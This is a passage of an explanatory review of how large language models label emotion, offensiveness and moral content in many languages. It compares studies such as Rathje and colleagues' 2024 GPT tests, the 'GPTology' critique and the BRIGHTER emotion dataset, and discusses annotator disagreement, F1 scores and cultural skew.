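# How language models detect emotion, offence and moral content across languages, and the risk of cultural skew

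## What it means to detect emotion, offence or moral content in a text

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer written instructions. One of their uses is to identify which emotion a post shows, whether it is offensive and which moral concerns it raises. Psychologists and political scientists want this to study collections of posts too large to read by hand, and online platforms want it to find abusive posts to delete or pass to a human moderator. LLMs can classify posts in many languages and can do so "zero-shot", meaning from an instruction alone, with no labelled examples.

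All three judgements depend on a reader, though, and readers learn from the people around them what counts as an insult or a disgrace. A model could learn some communities' meanings and norms well and others' badly. Its judgements would then be culturally skewed, and people whose customs it misinterpreted could have their posts removed or their views miscounted.

### One post, three questions

Consider a post invented for the purpose: "She left home without her father's permission, and the family has lost its name."

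Readers may disagree about which emotion the post shows. One reader, from a community where a family's reputation decides whom its children can marry, sees grief and shame. Another, who moved out at eighteen without asking anyone, sees sarcasm and, behind it, anger at the father. They may also disagree about whether the post is offensive. It contains no swear word or threat, but a reader may take it as a public insult to the daughter or the whole family, while someone else takes it as plain news. The most obvious moral concern in the post is respect for a father's authority, followed closely by loyalty to the family. However, a reader who objects to the idea that a grown woman needs permission may instead see a post about unequal treatment or harm to her.

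These readers cannot tell from the post who wrote it (a brother, a gossiping neighbour, the daughter's best friend) or whether the second half gives the writer's own verdict or bitterly repeats what the relatives keep saying. They fill the gaps from their own experience of families, which differs from reader to reader, so they can interpret the post differently without being careless.

### Whose emotion?

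"Emotion" can refer to what the writer felt, what the post expresses, what readers perceive in it, or what it makes them feel. These can differ, as when a reader perceives shame in the post and feels furious about it. The people in the story have feelings too, and the daughter may be relieved while the father is humiliated. In *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022), a model that predicted emotions separately for each person strongly outperformed models that treated the text as having one set of emotions.

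Most datasets record perceived emotion, because readers are easy to hire as annotators. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) present *BRIGHTER*, a collection of emotion-labelled texts in 28 languages. They define perceived emotion as "what emotion most people think the speaker might have felt", and add that nobody can know the speaker's true emotion from a short snippet.

The emotions a writer expresses can differ widely from those readers perceive. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) draws on 7,200 social media posts, all with pictures, collected from the people who wrote them. The researchers asked the writers which emotions they had expressed, then had three readers guess the answer for each of 1,440 posts. On F1, a score that runs from 0 to 1, the readers' majority vote matched the writers at only 0.48, while individual readers matched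 one another at 0.57. For joy, the figures were 0.58 and 0.82. Readers evidently interpret posts in a way that writers only partly share, so agreement among readers is weak evidence that they have understood the writer. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from 2025, matched the writers about as well as the readers did, at 0.49. The paper also cites earlier work in which readers from the writer's own social group were better at recognising the writer's emotions.

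Anger may be especially easy to miss. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) reports that writers and readers disagreed most about anger in a collection of Japanese posts, each labelled by its writer and three readers. Some angry writers used phrasing from which readers did not infer anger.

### Offensive language and hate speech

What counts as offensive depends on the dataset. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) labelled 14,100 English tweets for *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*. They counted a post as offensive if it contained an insult, a threat or any profanity, whether or not it was aimed at anyone. Under the narrower guidelines for *NaijaHate* (2024), a collection of Nigerian tweets, a rude word does not make a tweet offensive if it serves as an exclamation or if writers apply it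 to themselves. A tweet in which someone swears with relief on leaving a terrible job is therefore offensive only under the 2019 definition.

Hate speech is narrower than offensive language. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. It does not cover attacks on a state, a religious leader or an article of faith. The definition has no legal force, and international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech.

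Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, compared 20 definitions from research, official documents, platforms' rules and two chatbots. They treat all hate speech as offensive, but count an offensive post as hate speech only when its hostility is based on characteristics that the writer attributes to a group. They advise against defining hate speech by a list of protected groups, because such lists vary with culture and law. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, criticised many studies for conflating hate speech with offensive language, and sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither.

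The definition also affects a model's results. When Melis and colleagues put different definitions into the instructions for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5-XL, the scores changed, though not in the same direction for every model. All three models are small and old by now, but a newer model also has to apply some definition. If the instructions don't include one, the model uses whatever it learned in training.

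The invented post seems inoffensive on a quick reading. A reader who knows how serious it is for a family to "lose its name" may well count it as a veiled insult, which is offensive under the rules of Zampieri and colleagues. To call it hate speech, a reader would have to argue that it demeans her as a woman, perhaps because nobody would write it about a son.

### Moral concerns

Moral Foundations Theory is the usual framework for classifying moral content. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed it to explain why moralities differ so much between societies yet have recurring themes. On this theory, people share a few basic moral concerns, and each culture builds its own virtues and rules on them. The theory describes, rather than prescribes, what people moralise about. The original list had care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity), and a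 2023 revision split fairness into equality and proportionality. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) defines the six. Care is about avoiding harm to others, equality about equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality about reward according to merit. Loyalty is about cooperation within one's group and competition with outsiders, authority about deference to legitimate authorities and people of high status, and purity about avoiding contamination of body or spirit. Honour is not among the six, though *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* notes that some researchers have explored it as a candidate, along with liberty and ownership. An annotator (a person who labels texts) who thinks the invented post is about honour, as many would, has to label it as loyalty, authority or purity, or else mark it as moral in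 some unspecified way. Whether the foundations are the same everywhere is disputed, and *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports limited evidence outside Western societies for the first questionnaire that measured them.

A writer can raise a moral concern without endorsing it. "Her father had no right to forbid it" rejects the father's authority but is still about authority, and Trager and colleagues place resentment of hierarchy under the same foundation as respect for tradition. The writer of the invented post may share the family's view of the daughter or despise it, and the label "authority" would fit either way. Counting "authority" labels in a community's posts therefore measures how often its members write about authority, and is not evidence that they are deferential. The problem is more acute with hate speech. Under the *NaijaHate* guidelines, annotators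 have to bear in mind that people sometimes repeat someone else's hate speech in order to condemn it.

### Who decides the right answer

To score a model, researchers need a reference label for each text to treat as the correct answer. They get it by combining several annotators' answers. Zampieri and colleagues had two crowdworkers label each tweet, and the two agreed on every part of the label about 60% of the time. For the rest, they used a third person's label to reach a majority, so the final reference labels can hide a good deal of disagreement.

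The rule for combining annotators' answers can change a text's label. Suppose one of three annotators marks purity in the invented post. Trager and colleagues count a foundation as present if at least half of the annotators marked it, so they would not label the post with purity. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, used the same Reddit comments but counted a foundation as present if even one annotator had marked it, so they would. Muhammad and colleagues require at least two annotators to see an emotion, and an average strength above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. Suppose two of five annotators see anger and the other three see none. If the two see mild anger, the average is 0.4 and the text is not labelled angry, but if they see moderate anger, the average is 0.8 and it is.

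Researchers also differ on how to handle disagreement between annotators. Cao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus*, had three trained students label Chinese posts and discuss the disputed ones until they reached a consensus. Agreement still varied widely by topic, with kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) ranging from 0.92 for posts about animal protection to 0.45 for posts about people's livelihoods. Trager and colleagues warn that pushing for agreement can suppress real differences in moral judgement. Their annotators were undergraduates at a private university who leaned liberal and came from families richer than the American average. Two months of training made them consistent with a coding manual but did not make them representative of other people.

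When a study reports that a model is "accurate", it means the model agreed with particular people under a particular rule. Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, treat human annotators as the "gold standard", as is customary, but concede that the standard is imperfect. If the annotators of the invented post had all grown up where daughters leave home freely, a model that correctly captured how the daughter's own neighbours would read it could be marked wrong.

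### From word lists to instructions

The oldest automatic method, in use since the 1960s, is the word list. A program counts how many words in a text belong to a category such as "anger" or "religion". The method is easy to run and anyone can check the result, but it ignores context. Kučera and Mehl (2022), in *Beyond English*, give the example of "fine", which can mean pleasant or a penalty. Translating a list is also difficult, because emotion words differ in meaning across languages. English "anger" is close in meaning to "rage", while its counterparts in Austronesian languages are closer to "pride". Most lists would also fail on the invented post, because it names no emotion.

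The next method was fine-tuning, in which researchers take a language model, often an older and smaller one such as BERT, and train it further on thousands of labelled examples of a single task. The best BERT model that Trager and colleagues trained reached an F1 of 0.51 for detecting purity in English Reddit comments. Such models do worse on text from a different source. The team also had English tweets labelled using the same theory, and when they trained BERT on the tweets and tested it on the Reddit comments, the F1 for purity was 0.34. Training on the Reddit comments and testing on the tweets gave 0.28.

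Zero-shot LLMs need no labelled examples. Rathje and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo which emotion best represented the writer's mental state, or whether a post was offensive. For morals, they gave GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo the definition of a moral foundation and asked whether a comment expressed it. The emotion question was about the writer, but the labels used to score the answers came from readers. Zero-shot classification has been less accurate, at least with small models. On the same purity task where BERT reached 0.51, Trager and colleagues got between 0.10 and 0.17 from Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B without examples. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of 2026.

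### Why 98% accuracy can mean nothing

Moral language is rare, so accuracy, the share of all comments that a model labels correctly, is a misleading measure. If 20 of 1,000 comments appeal to purity, a model that never flags purity has an accuracy of 0.98 even though it misses all 20.

Now take a model that flags 60 comments and is right about 10 of them. It has raised 50 false alarms and missed 10 true cases, so it is right about 940 comments and its accuracy falls to 0.94. Two other measures show what it has achieved. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 10 out of 60, or 0.17. Recall is the share of true cases that the model found: 10 out of 20, or 0.50. F1 combines them:

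F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.17 × 0.50 ÷ (0.17 + 0.50) ≈ 0.25

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't score well by flagging everything. A model that flagged all 1,000 comments would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.02 and an F1 of about 0.04. When a task has several labels, researchers often average the F1 scores for each label ("macro" F1), so that a rare emotion counts as much as a common one.

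The proportions in this example are realistic. In the corpus of Trager and colleagues, 323 of 16,123 comments (2%) carry the purity label. However, F1 does not correct errors in the reference labels. Some of those 50 false alarms may be comments in which readers from another community would readily have seen purity.

### Language, country and culture

Studies in this field usually report results by language, but speakers of one language can belong to different cultures, so a score for a language is not a score for a culture. Kučera and Mehl point out that English is an official language in at least 58 countries and is used differently among them. Australians associate the word "old" more with age, while Americans associate it more with the past. English speakers in Asia and Polynesia show stronger patterns of respect than those in Western countries, where manners are more egalitarian. This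 difference is directly relevant to interpreting a sentence about a father's permission.

Countries are no better as a stand-in. Muhammad and colleagues' collection includes Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, all spoken in Nigeria, and Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese, all spoken in Indonesia. It also has separate Brazilian and Mozambican sets for Portuguese. Even with separate sets, each country's readers are thinly represented, because five people labelled the Brazilian set and three labelled the Mozambican one.

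## The 2024 study that tested all three abilities in twelve languages

The first broad test of these abilities appeared in August 2024 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Rathje and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT models label 47,925 texts that people had already labelled, drawn from 15 collections of tweets, news headlines and Reddit comments. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 mostly in April 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in February 2024, so all three models are now several generations old. They concluded that GPT is an effective tool for analysing psychological content in many languages. Researchers who disagreed published their own experiments.

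The prompts were a sentence or two long. For sentiment, the researchers asked, "Is the sentiment of this text positive, neutral, or negative?" For offensiveness, they asked, "Is the following (Turkish) post offensive?" In every prompt, they told the model to answer only with a number. The instructions were in English even when the text was not.

The offensiveness prompt did not define "offensive", but the people who labelled the English tweets used a definition that counts any profanity as offensive. A model that labelled a tweet with a cheerful swear word as inoffensive would therefore be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

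### Which ability in which language

The study did cover emotion, offensiveness and morals, and it did cover twelve languages, but it tested all three abilities only in English. Every other language appears in a single task:

- Sentiment: English, Arabic, Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Yoruba, Igbo, Twi, Kinyarwanda and Tsonga
- Discrete emotions, such as anger or joy: English and Indonesian
- Offensiveness: English and Turkish
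- Moral foundations: English

English also supplies 30,900 of the texts, nearly two-thirds. The evidence on discrete emotions outside English consists of about 440 Indonesian tweets.

Sentiment is a much coarser judgement than emotion. Most readers anywhere would probably call the invented post about the daughter who left home negative, even if they disagreed about which emotion it expressed. A good sentiment score in Hausa is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell shame from anger in Hausa.

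### The correlations in the abstract

Rathje and colleagues report in their abstract correlations of 0.59 to 0.77 between GPT and human annotators, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for English word lists. These figures come from 213 English headlines, although a reader could easily take them as a summary of all twelve languages.

Eight people had rated each headline from 1 to 7 for sentiment, anger, fear, joy and sadness. The researchers compared the average ratings with GPT's using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the texts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation was 0.77 for sentiment and ranged from 0.59 (fear) to 0.70 (joy) for the four emotions, where the older GPT-4 did slightly better on average.

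The models still convincingly outperformed the word lists, and they had probably not seen the ratings in training because the headlines were not publicly available. Rathje and colleagues reasonably caution that the makers of one word list had validated it against people's behaviour and self-descriptions, and had not necessarily designed it to match what annotators perceive.

### Scores against specialised models

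For the other tasks, the researchers compared GPT with the best model in the paper that each dataset came from. Most of these models were fine-tuned language models. The table shows the F1 of whichever GPT version did best.

| Task | Language | Best GPT version | GPT F1 | Rival F1 | Year of rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | English | 3.5 Turbo | 0.685 | 0.677 | 2017 |
| Sentiment | Arabic | 4 Turbo | 0.746 | 0.610 | 2017 |
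| Emotions | English | 4 Turbo | 0.782 | 0.785 | 2020 |
| Emotions | Indonesian | 4 Turbo | 0.785 | 0.795 | 2020 |
| Offensiveness | English | 4 | 0.746 | 0.829 | 2019 |
| Offensiveness | Turkish | 4 Turbo | 0.762 | 0.826 | 2020 |
| Sentiment | Swahili | 3.5 Turbo | 0.560 | 0.657 | 2023 |
| Sentiment | Hausa | 4 Turbo | 0.682 | 0.826 | 2023 |
| Sentiment | Amharic | 4 Turbo | 0.646 | 0.640 | 2023 |
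| Sentiment | Yoruba | 4 Turbo | 0.681 | 0.800 | 2023 |
| Sentiment | Igbo | 4 | 0.622 | 0.830 | 2023 |
| Sentiment | Twi | 4 | 0.505 | 0.675 | 2023 |
| Sentiment | Kinyarwanda | 4 Turbo | 0.661 | 0.726 | 2023 |
| Sentiment | Tsonga | 4 Turbo | 0.448 | 0.607 | 2023 |

GPT beat its rivals in three of the fourteen comparisons. Two of those were against models from 2017, which were not large language models, and the third was in Amharic, where GPT led by 0.006. The Arabic figure is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives the best Arabic score as 0.720, from GPT-3.5 Turbo, though that would still beat the rival's 0.610. GPT practically tied with its rivals on emotions and was clearly behind on offensiveness.

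The comparison puts GPT at a disadvantage in one respect, because a model fine-tuned on part of a dataset can learn the habits of the people who labelled it, while a zero-shot model can't. This matters most for Turkish, where most tweets had only one annotator, so a score partly measures agreement with that person's judgement. The researchers also discarded any output that triggered a content filter in Microsoft's Azure service, which they used for most of the GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo tests. In an offensiveness test, the discarded posts probably include some of the most blatant ones, which are the easiest to label.

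In the eight African languages, the best GPT version for each language averaged 0.600, while the fine-tuned models averaged 0.720. The GPT average slightly overstates what a researcher without labelled tweets could expect, because they wouldn't know to use GPT-3.5 Turbo for Swahili and GPT-4 for Igbo.

Scores improved a lot between versions. The African average rose from 0.455 with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.520 with GPT-4 and 0.600 with GPT-4 Turbo. The score for Tsonga, which has about 7 million speakers, rose from 0.281, worse than guessing, to 0.302 and then 0.448. The Amharic score rose from 0.226 to 0.646. The Tsonga test had only 234 tweets, and a percentage measured on so few tweets is uncertain by about six points either way, but the rise is bigger than that.

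Memorization could explain part of the last increase, from 0.520 to 0.600. The African tweets and their labels became public in 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo's training data runs to December 2023, so it may include them. The two older models' training data ended in 2021, according to the researchers, so it could not. The earlier rise from 0.455 to 0.520 therefore looks like real progress.

Newer versions were not always better. On English sentiment, F1 fell from 0.685 to 0.633 and then to 0.615. GPT-4 more often labelled neutral tweets positive or negative, and GPT-4 Turbo did so to a lesser extent.

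Results were weakest for moral foundations. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.534 for care, but only 0.192 for purity and 0.174 for proportionality, and GPT-4 Turbo did worse on all three. Accuracy for individual foundations ranged from 0.899 to 0.980, but high accuracy is uninformative when labels are this rare.

### Repeated runs and a translated prompt

GPT can give different answers to the same question, even at the setting meant to make its output most predictable. To measure this variation, Rathje and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo twice on the African tweets, a day apart. Agreement between the runs was nearly perfect, with kappa between 0.93 and 0.99. They also translated the emotion prompt into Indonesian with Google Translate, and the answers agreed with those to the English prompt at a kappa of 0.95.

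The 0.93 was for Tsonga, the language with the lowest F1. GPT-4 Turbo gave nearly the same answers to Tsonga tweets on both days, and many were wrong both times, so stable output was not a sign of accuracy. The Indonesian check is reassuring about the language of the instructions, at least for one model and one task, but it does not show whether changing their wording would affect the results.

### The argument that these tools make research less Western

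Psychologists have long drawn most of their data from "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. Rathje and colleagues argue that text analysis has a similar bias, partly because of its tools. Word lists are expensive to translate. A fine-tuned model tends to work only in the language of its training data, and may need tens of thousands of labelled texts. If one English prompt works in many languages, a psychologist can analyse texts in Twi almost as cheaply as texts in English.

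The researchers acknowledge evidence that GPT's own answers on psychological tasks resemble those of people in WEIRD societies. They reply that GPT still matched the combined judgements of native speakers well and suits multilingual work better than earlier tools. On balance, they think it could move research beyond the WEIRD perspective.

The argument for using GPT is strongest for languages with no labelled training data, because researchers have no good alternative. The study excluded the two best test cases, Tigrinya and Oromo, because the rival models had never trained on them. The African collection has test tweets for both languages but no training tweets. *AfroXLMR-Social* (Belay, Azime and colleagues, 2025) later reported F1 scores of only about 0.24 for each, using a model adapted to African social media. GPT might have scored much higher.

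Easier access can also mislead researchers if accuracy varies between languages. If a psychologist used GPT-4 Turbo to compare how negative Hausa and Tsonga tweets are, an apparent difference between the two groups of speakers could easily come from the model's errors, because its F1 is 0.682 for Hausa and 0.448 for Tsonga. The study also can't establish how much accuracy drops from English to the African languages, because the tweets and annotators differ and the English sentiment F1 averages only the positive and negative labels.

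Rathje and colleagues had no detailed information about the backgrounds of the native speakers who served as annotators, and say this made it difficult to check whether GPT favoured some annotators' judgements over others'. A model could match the majority of Hausa annotators while systematically misreading tweets from a group that few of them belong to.

### The "GPTology" critique

In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (July 2024), Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues coined "GPTology" for the hasty use of LLMs in psychology, whether to replace human participants or as an all-purpose text-analysis tool. They dispute the conclusion of Rathje and colleagues, pointing out that small fine-tuned models did better than GPT in most of the comparisons.

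Their main text experiment used 2,983 social media posts. They asked ChatGPT, in its GPT-3.5 version, whether each post contained moral language and of which kind, and scored its answers against those of trained annotators:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.22 |
| Word list | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT, with a few examples in the prompt | 0.32 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.48 |
| ChatGPT, fine-tuned | 0.53 |

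Zero-shot ChatGPT scored lower than a word list, a method it had easily outperformed on English headlines. Its odds of labelling a post as moral were more than ten times those of the human raters. Fine-tuning the same model more than doubled its score, so it evidently could learn the task but needed examples to apply the annotators' idea of moral language.

When the critics also changed the order in which the prompt defined the foundations, ChatGPT became 56% less likely to label a post "care" and 164% more likely to label it "purity". This is a serious concern for anyone counting purity in a community's posts, but it doesn't apply directly to Rathje and colleagues, who asked about one foundation at a time.

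A further experiment provides some of the missing evidence about annotators. Abdurahman and colleagues knew the demographics and questionnaire scores of the people who labelled the posts. ChatGPT's odds of agreeing with an annotator were 142% higher for individualistic annotators, 30% lower for collectivist ones and only 4% lower for conservatives. Some of the other estimates are hard to believe, such as a rise of more than 31,000% for annotators who care most about avoiding harm, so the directions of the effects are more trustworthy than their sizes. "Collectivist" here describes a person's questionnaire answers, and such people can live anywhere. Still, this is direct evidence that a model's labels can match one kind of reader's judgments better than another's, which a single F1 score would hide.

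Other parts of the critique are less relevant to labelling. The critics gave GPT-3.5 a moral questionnaire 1,000 times and found its answers 43 to 121 times less varied than those of people from 19 populations. This is a good reason not to replace survey participants with a model, but Rathje and colleagues did not propose that. It doesn't show that the model labels texts badly, because a labeller should give consistent answers.

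### What the two sides establish

Both teams found that zero-shot GPT was poor at identifying moral foundations and that fine-tuning worked better where labelled data exist. They disagree about how to interpret a fine-tuned model's scores on unfamiliar texts. Rathje and colleagues took a BERT model trained on tweets and tested it on Reddit comments. GPT beat it on several foundations, and they concluded that GPT is more flexible. On morals, at least, Abdurahman and colleagues have the stronger argument. They pointed out that, in the same scores, BERT still beat GPT-4 Turbo on three of the four foundations compared, and GPT-4 on two.

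The labelling experiment covers only moral language, mostly with GPT-3.5, and does not compare languages. It therefore does not affect the results for emotions in English and Indonesian or for offensiveness in English and Turkish. In the earlier tests, GPT-4 averaged 0.34 on moral foundations, above the word list's 0.27, though the two scores come from different sets of texts.

The critics concede that zero-shot LLMs may still perform acceptably for understudied populations, where labelled data are scarce, and let researchers look into urgent questions. They want researchers to check the model against a small set of human labels before each new task. This is sensible advice, but it reduces the savings that the WEIRD argument relies on, because someone still has to find Twi speakers, decide which of them to ask, and pay them.

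Later work has mostly taken this middle position. *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification* (2025) refined prompts on a third of each hand-labelled dataset and tested them on the rest. It found that LLMs can validly code psychological content if researchers do this kind of checking. *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research* (2025) recommends ways to get replicable results.

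### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole study with models from 2025 or 2026. The Center for Conflict and Cooperation's software guide, *Psychological Text Analysis with nalanda*, adapts the method to GPT-5 mini, but its perfect scores come from four made-up example sentences.

The closest repeat of the study covers sentiment in African languages. Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) combined the African tweets with film reviews in *AfroBench*, a benchmark they later extended to newer models. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.680 and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.683, against 0.721 for a fine-tuned model. This gap is much narrower than the 0.12 in the earlier study, but the texts are not quite the same. These scores also come from the best of five prompts, and GPT-4o averaged 0.646 across all five. Ojo and colleagues caution that the test texts may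 have been in the models' training data.

Scores improved unevenly across languages. Belay and colleagues list results from that benchmark in which GPT-4o reached 0.756 on Amharic tweets but only 0.465 on Tsonga, barely above GPT-4 Turbo's 0.448. Gemini 1.5 did better on Tsonga, with 0.559. Ojo and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, from April 2025, but only on a smaller set of tasks that included translation and mathematics and left out sentiment. It averaged 67 points out of 100 in African languages and 81 in English.

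There is little data on 2026 models beyond a benchmark by the industry site AIMultiple, in which GPT 5.5 averaged 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4.6 79% across emotion, hatefulness, irony, offensiveness and sentiment. These accuracy figures can't be compared directly with the F1 scores above. There is more research on moral foundations. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) again found that fine-tuned models outperformed prompted ones.

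The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo and very likely read Tsonga better. It is harder to predict how much closer they would come to the reference labels. Once a model understands the language, much of the remaining error may reflect particular annotators' judgments about what counts as neutral, offensive or moral, which a more capable model's answers wouldn't necessarily match.

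## Emotion in different languages

Rathje and colleagues tested GPT on discrete emotions only in English and Indonesian. Researchers have since collected emotion labels in dozens of languages, usually using the same short list of emotions for each. Psychologists disagree about what emotions are, so it is unclear whether one list can work for every language.

### One list of emotions for everyone

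Basic-emotion theories, which owe most to the American psychologist Paul Ekman, hold that a few emotions are part of human biology and shared by people everywhere. Ekman's list of six is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Culture still matters on this view, because each society has "display rules" about who may show which emotion and when. An employee furious with a manager may swear about it online in one country and post a polite complaint in another, but the emotion is anger in both. If these theories are right, one list of labels would work for every language, as long as it was translated accurately. To work in a new language, a model would only have to learn how people there show or hide the same few emotions.

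According to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain constructs emotions from concepts that culture helps to shape, and emotions are neither hard-wired nor universal. On this view, "anger" is a category that English speakers have learned for grouping many different experiences, and speakers of another language may group them differently. Asking everyone to use the English list of emotions would force some annotators to pick the least bad label. They might all pick the same one, so their agreement would not prove that the label fits.

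*Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) describes the universal view as long-standing and the constructionist view as increasingly prominent. It also describes appraisal theory, in which an emotion depends on how a person judges an event against their own goals and values. Under this theory, people in different cultures will feel different things about the same event, even if they share all their emotion words. A model could therefore interpret every Hindi emotion word correctly and still mispredict what a Hindi speaker feels when a daughter moves out.

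Words like "frustration", "pride", "shame" and "guilt" are the hardest to fit into a single list of emotion labels for all languages. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023) notes that "I feel frustrated" has a direct translation in Chinese, but that a Chinese speaker may use a different phrase in the same situation. In the research it reviews, people in Eastern cultures express shame more often than people in Western cultures and regard it more favourably, but tend to hold back pride, which Westerners show openly. An annotator can correctly label both a Japanese post and an American post "pride", even though the Japanese writer, unlike the American, may have broken a norm by expressing it.

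Shame and guilt are hard to separate even within one language. Turdubaeva and Lee cite research in which the two are often intertwined in collectivist societies such as China and India, where shame helps hold the group together. In that research, individualist societies such as Sweden put more weight on personal guilt. These are sweeping generalisations, but they give good reason to doubt that a translated label "guilt" covers the same cases everywhere.

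The largest multilingual dataset avoids the problem by leaving these words out. An annotator who saw shame in the invented post about the daughter who left home would have to label it sadness, or perhaps fear. Good scores on such a dataset are therefore not evidence that a model can handle hard cases like this one.

### BRIGHTER and its 28 languages

*BRIGHTER* is an emotion dataset of nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages. Muhammad and colleagues had fluent speakers label each text for joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust, marking as many as applied. By their count, 15 to 17 of the languages could be called low-resource, meaning they have little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak them.

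The tests covered five open models dating from 2023 to early 2025. Each prompt included eight labelled examples, so the results are few-shot. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest average macro-F1, at 0.497. It scored 0.797 in Hindi, 0.723 in Latin American Spanish, 0.557 in English, 0.250 in Yoruba and 0.204 in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique.

English ranked only ninth for Qwen2.5-72B, behind languages including Marathi, Romanian and Afrikaans. The model is surely no better at Marathi than at English, so its scores must partly reflect something other than its ability in each language.

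One reason is that the texts differ. For Hindi and Marathi, the researchers asked annotators to make up emotional sentences on a given topic, such as family, and nearly 80% of the Hindi test sentences carry a single label. A sentence written to express joy is easier to label than a Reddit post that mixes joy and sadness. The Yoruba texts come from the news, where the writer's feelings are often hard to identify. The Afrikaans texts come from speeches, and the Algerian Arabic ones from a novel that the team translated from French.

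The labelling also differs between languages. The English set had 122 annotators, with 5 to 30 for each text, while the same three people labelled the whole Yoruba set. Under *BRIGHTER*'s rule for combining answers, if three people read a text, two who see mild anger are enough for the label, but if five people read it, two are not enough. The English set also has no disgust label, because too few texts showed it, so its macro-F1 averages fewer emotions. These differences make *BRIGHTER* much better for comparing models within a language than for comparing languages.

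### How far training closes the gap

*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that used these texts and added four more African languages. More than 700 people signed up. In one track, teams could train their systems on labelled texts in the test language. In another, they had to use labelled texts from other languages, a method called cross-lingual transfer. The table compares the winners' macro-F1 with that of Qwen2.5-72B.

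| Language | Qwen2.5-72B, eight examples | Best system trained on the language | Best system trained only on other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.797 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| Spanish (Latin American) | 0.723 | 0.849 | 0.831 |
| English | 0.557 | 0.823 | 0.797 |
| Hausa | 0.438 | 0.751 | 0.709 |
| Portuguese (Mozambican) | 0.404 | 0.548 | 0.555 |
| Swahili | 0.274 | 0.386 | 0.381 |
| Yoruba | 0.250 | 0.461 | 0.360 |
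| Emakhuwa | 0.204 | 0.325 | 0.210 |

Training helped in every language but did not bring the languages closer together. The gap between Hindi and Emakhuwa stayed at about 0.60, and the gap between English and Yoruba grew from 0.31 to 0.36. Hausa was the exception and nearly caught up with English. Training does not account for all of the improvement. The team that won in 20 of 28 languages combined GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and three smaller models, and fine-tuned only two of the five.

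The last column helps to explain the poor English score. The winning English system in that track was a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2, a smaller model than Qwen2.5-72B, and it scored 0.797 without training on any of the English texts. Since it is very unlikely to have known more English than Qwen2.5-72B, it probably learned from the other languages how this project's annotators used the labels, such as how faint an emotion could be and still count. Qwen2.5-72B had only eight examples to learn this from. But training on other languages was almost useless for Emakhuwa, where the best score was 0.210.

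In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and several "decision models" on ten social media datasets in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. Decision models return a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. Without labelled examples, GPT-6 Luna and the two best decision models scored on average about 0.01 below small models fine-tuned on the dataset being tested, although the researchers could not rule out a true gap of 0.04 or 0.05. The same three models beat models fine-tuned on a different dataset by 0.08 to 0.15. On individual datasets, either fine-tuning or working without labelled examples could score up to 0.22 higher.

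A researcher who wants to sort Italian tweets by emotion can therefore probably do so without training data now. The task was easy, though, because it covered four emotions (joy, sadness, anger and fear) and excluded every text that showed more than one of them. It also included no low-resource languages, so how well GPT-6 Luna detects emotion in a language such as Yoruba remains unknown.

### Situations that feel different in different places

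A model can process a language accurately and still attribute to its speakers the emotions Americans would feel. Havaldar and colleagues looked for this problem in the models of 2023. Part of their study examined embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model, with similar words close together. They measured the distance between each pair of 271 emotion words, first in models trained on a single language and then in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model.

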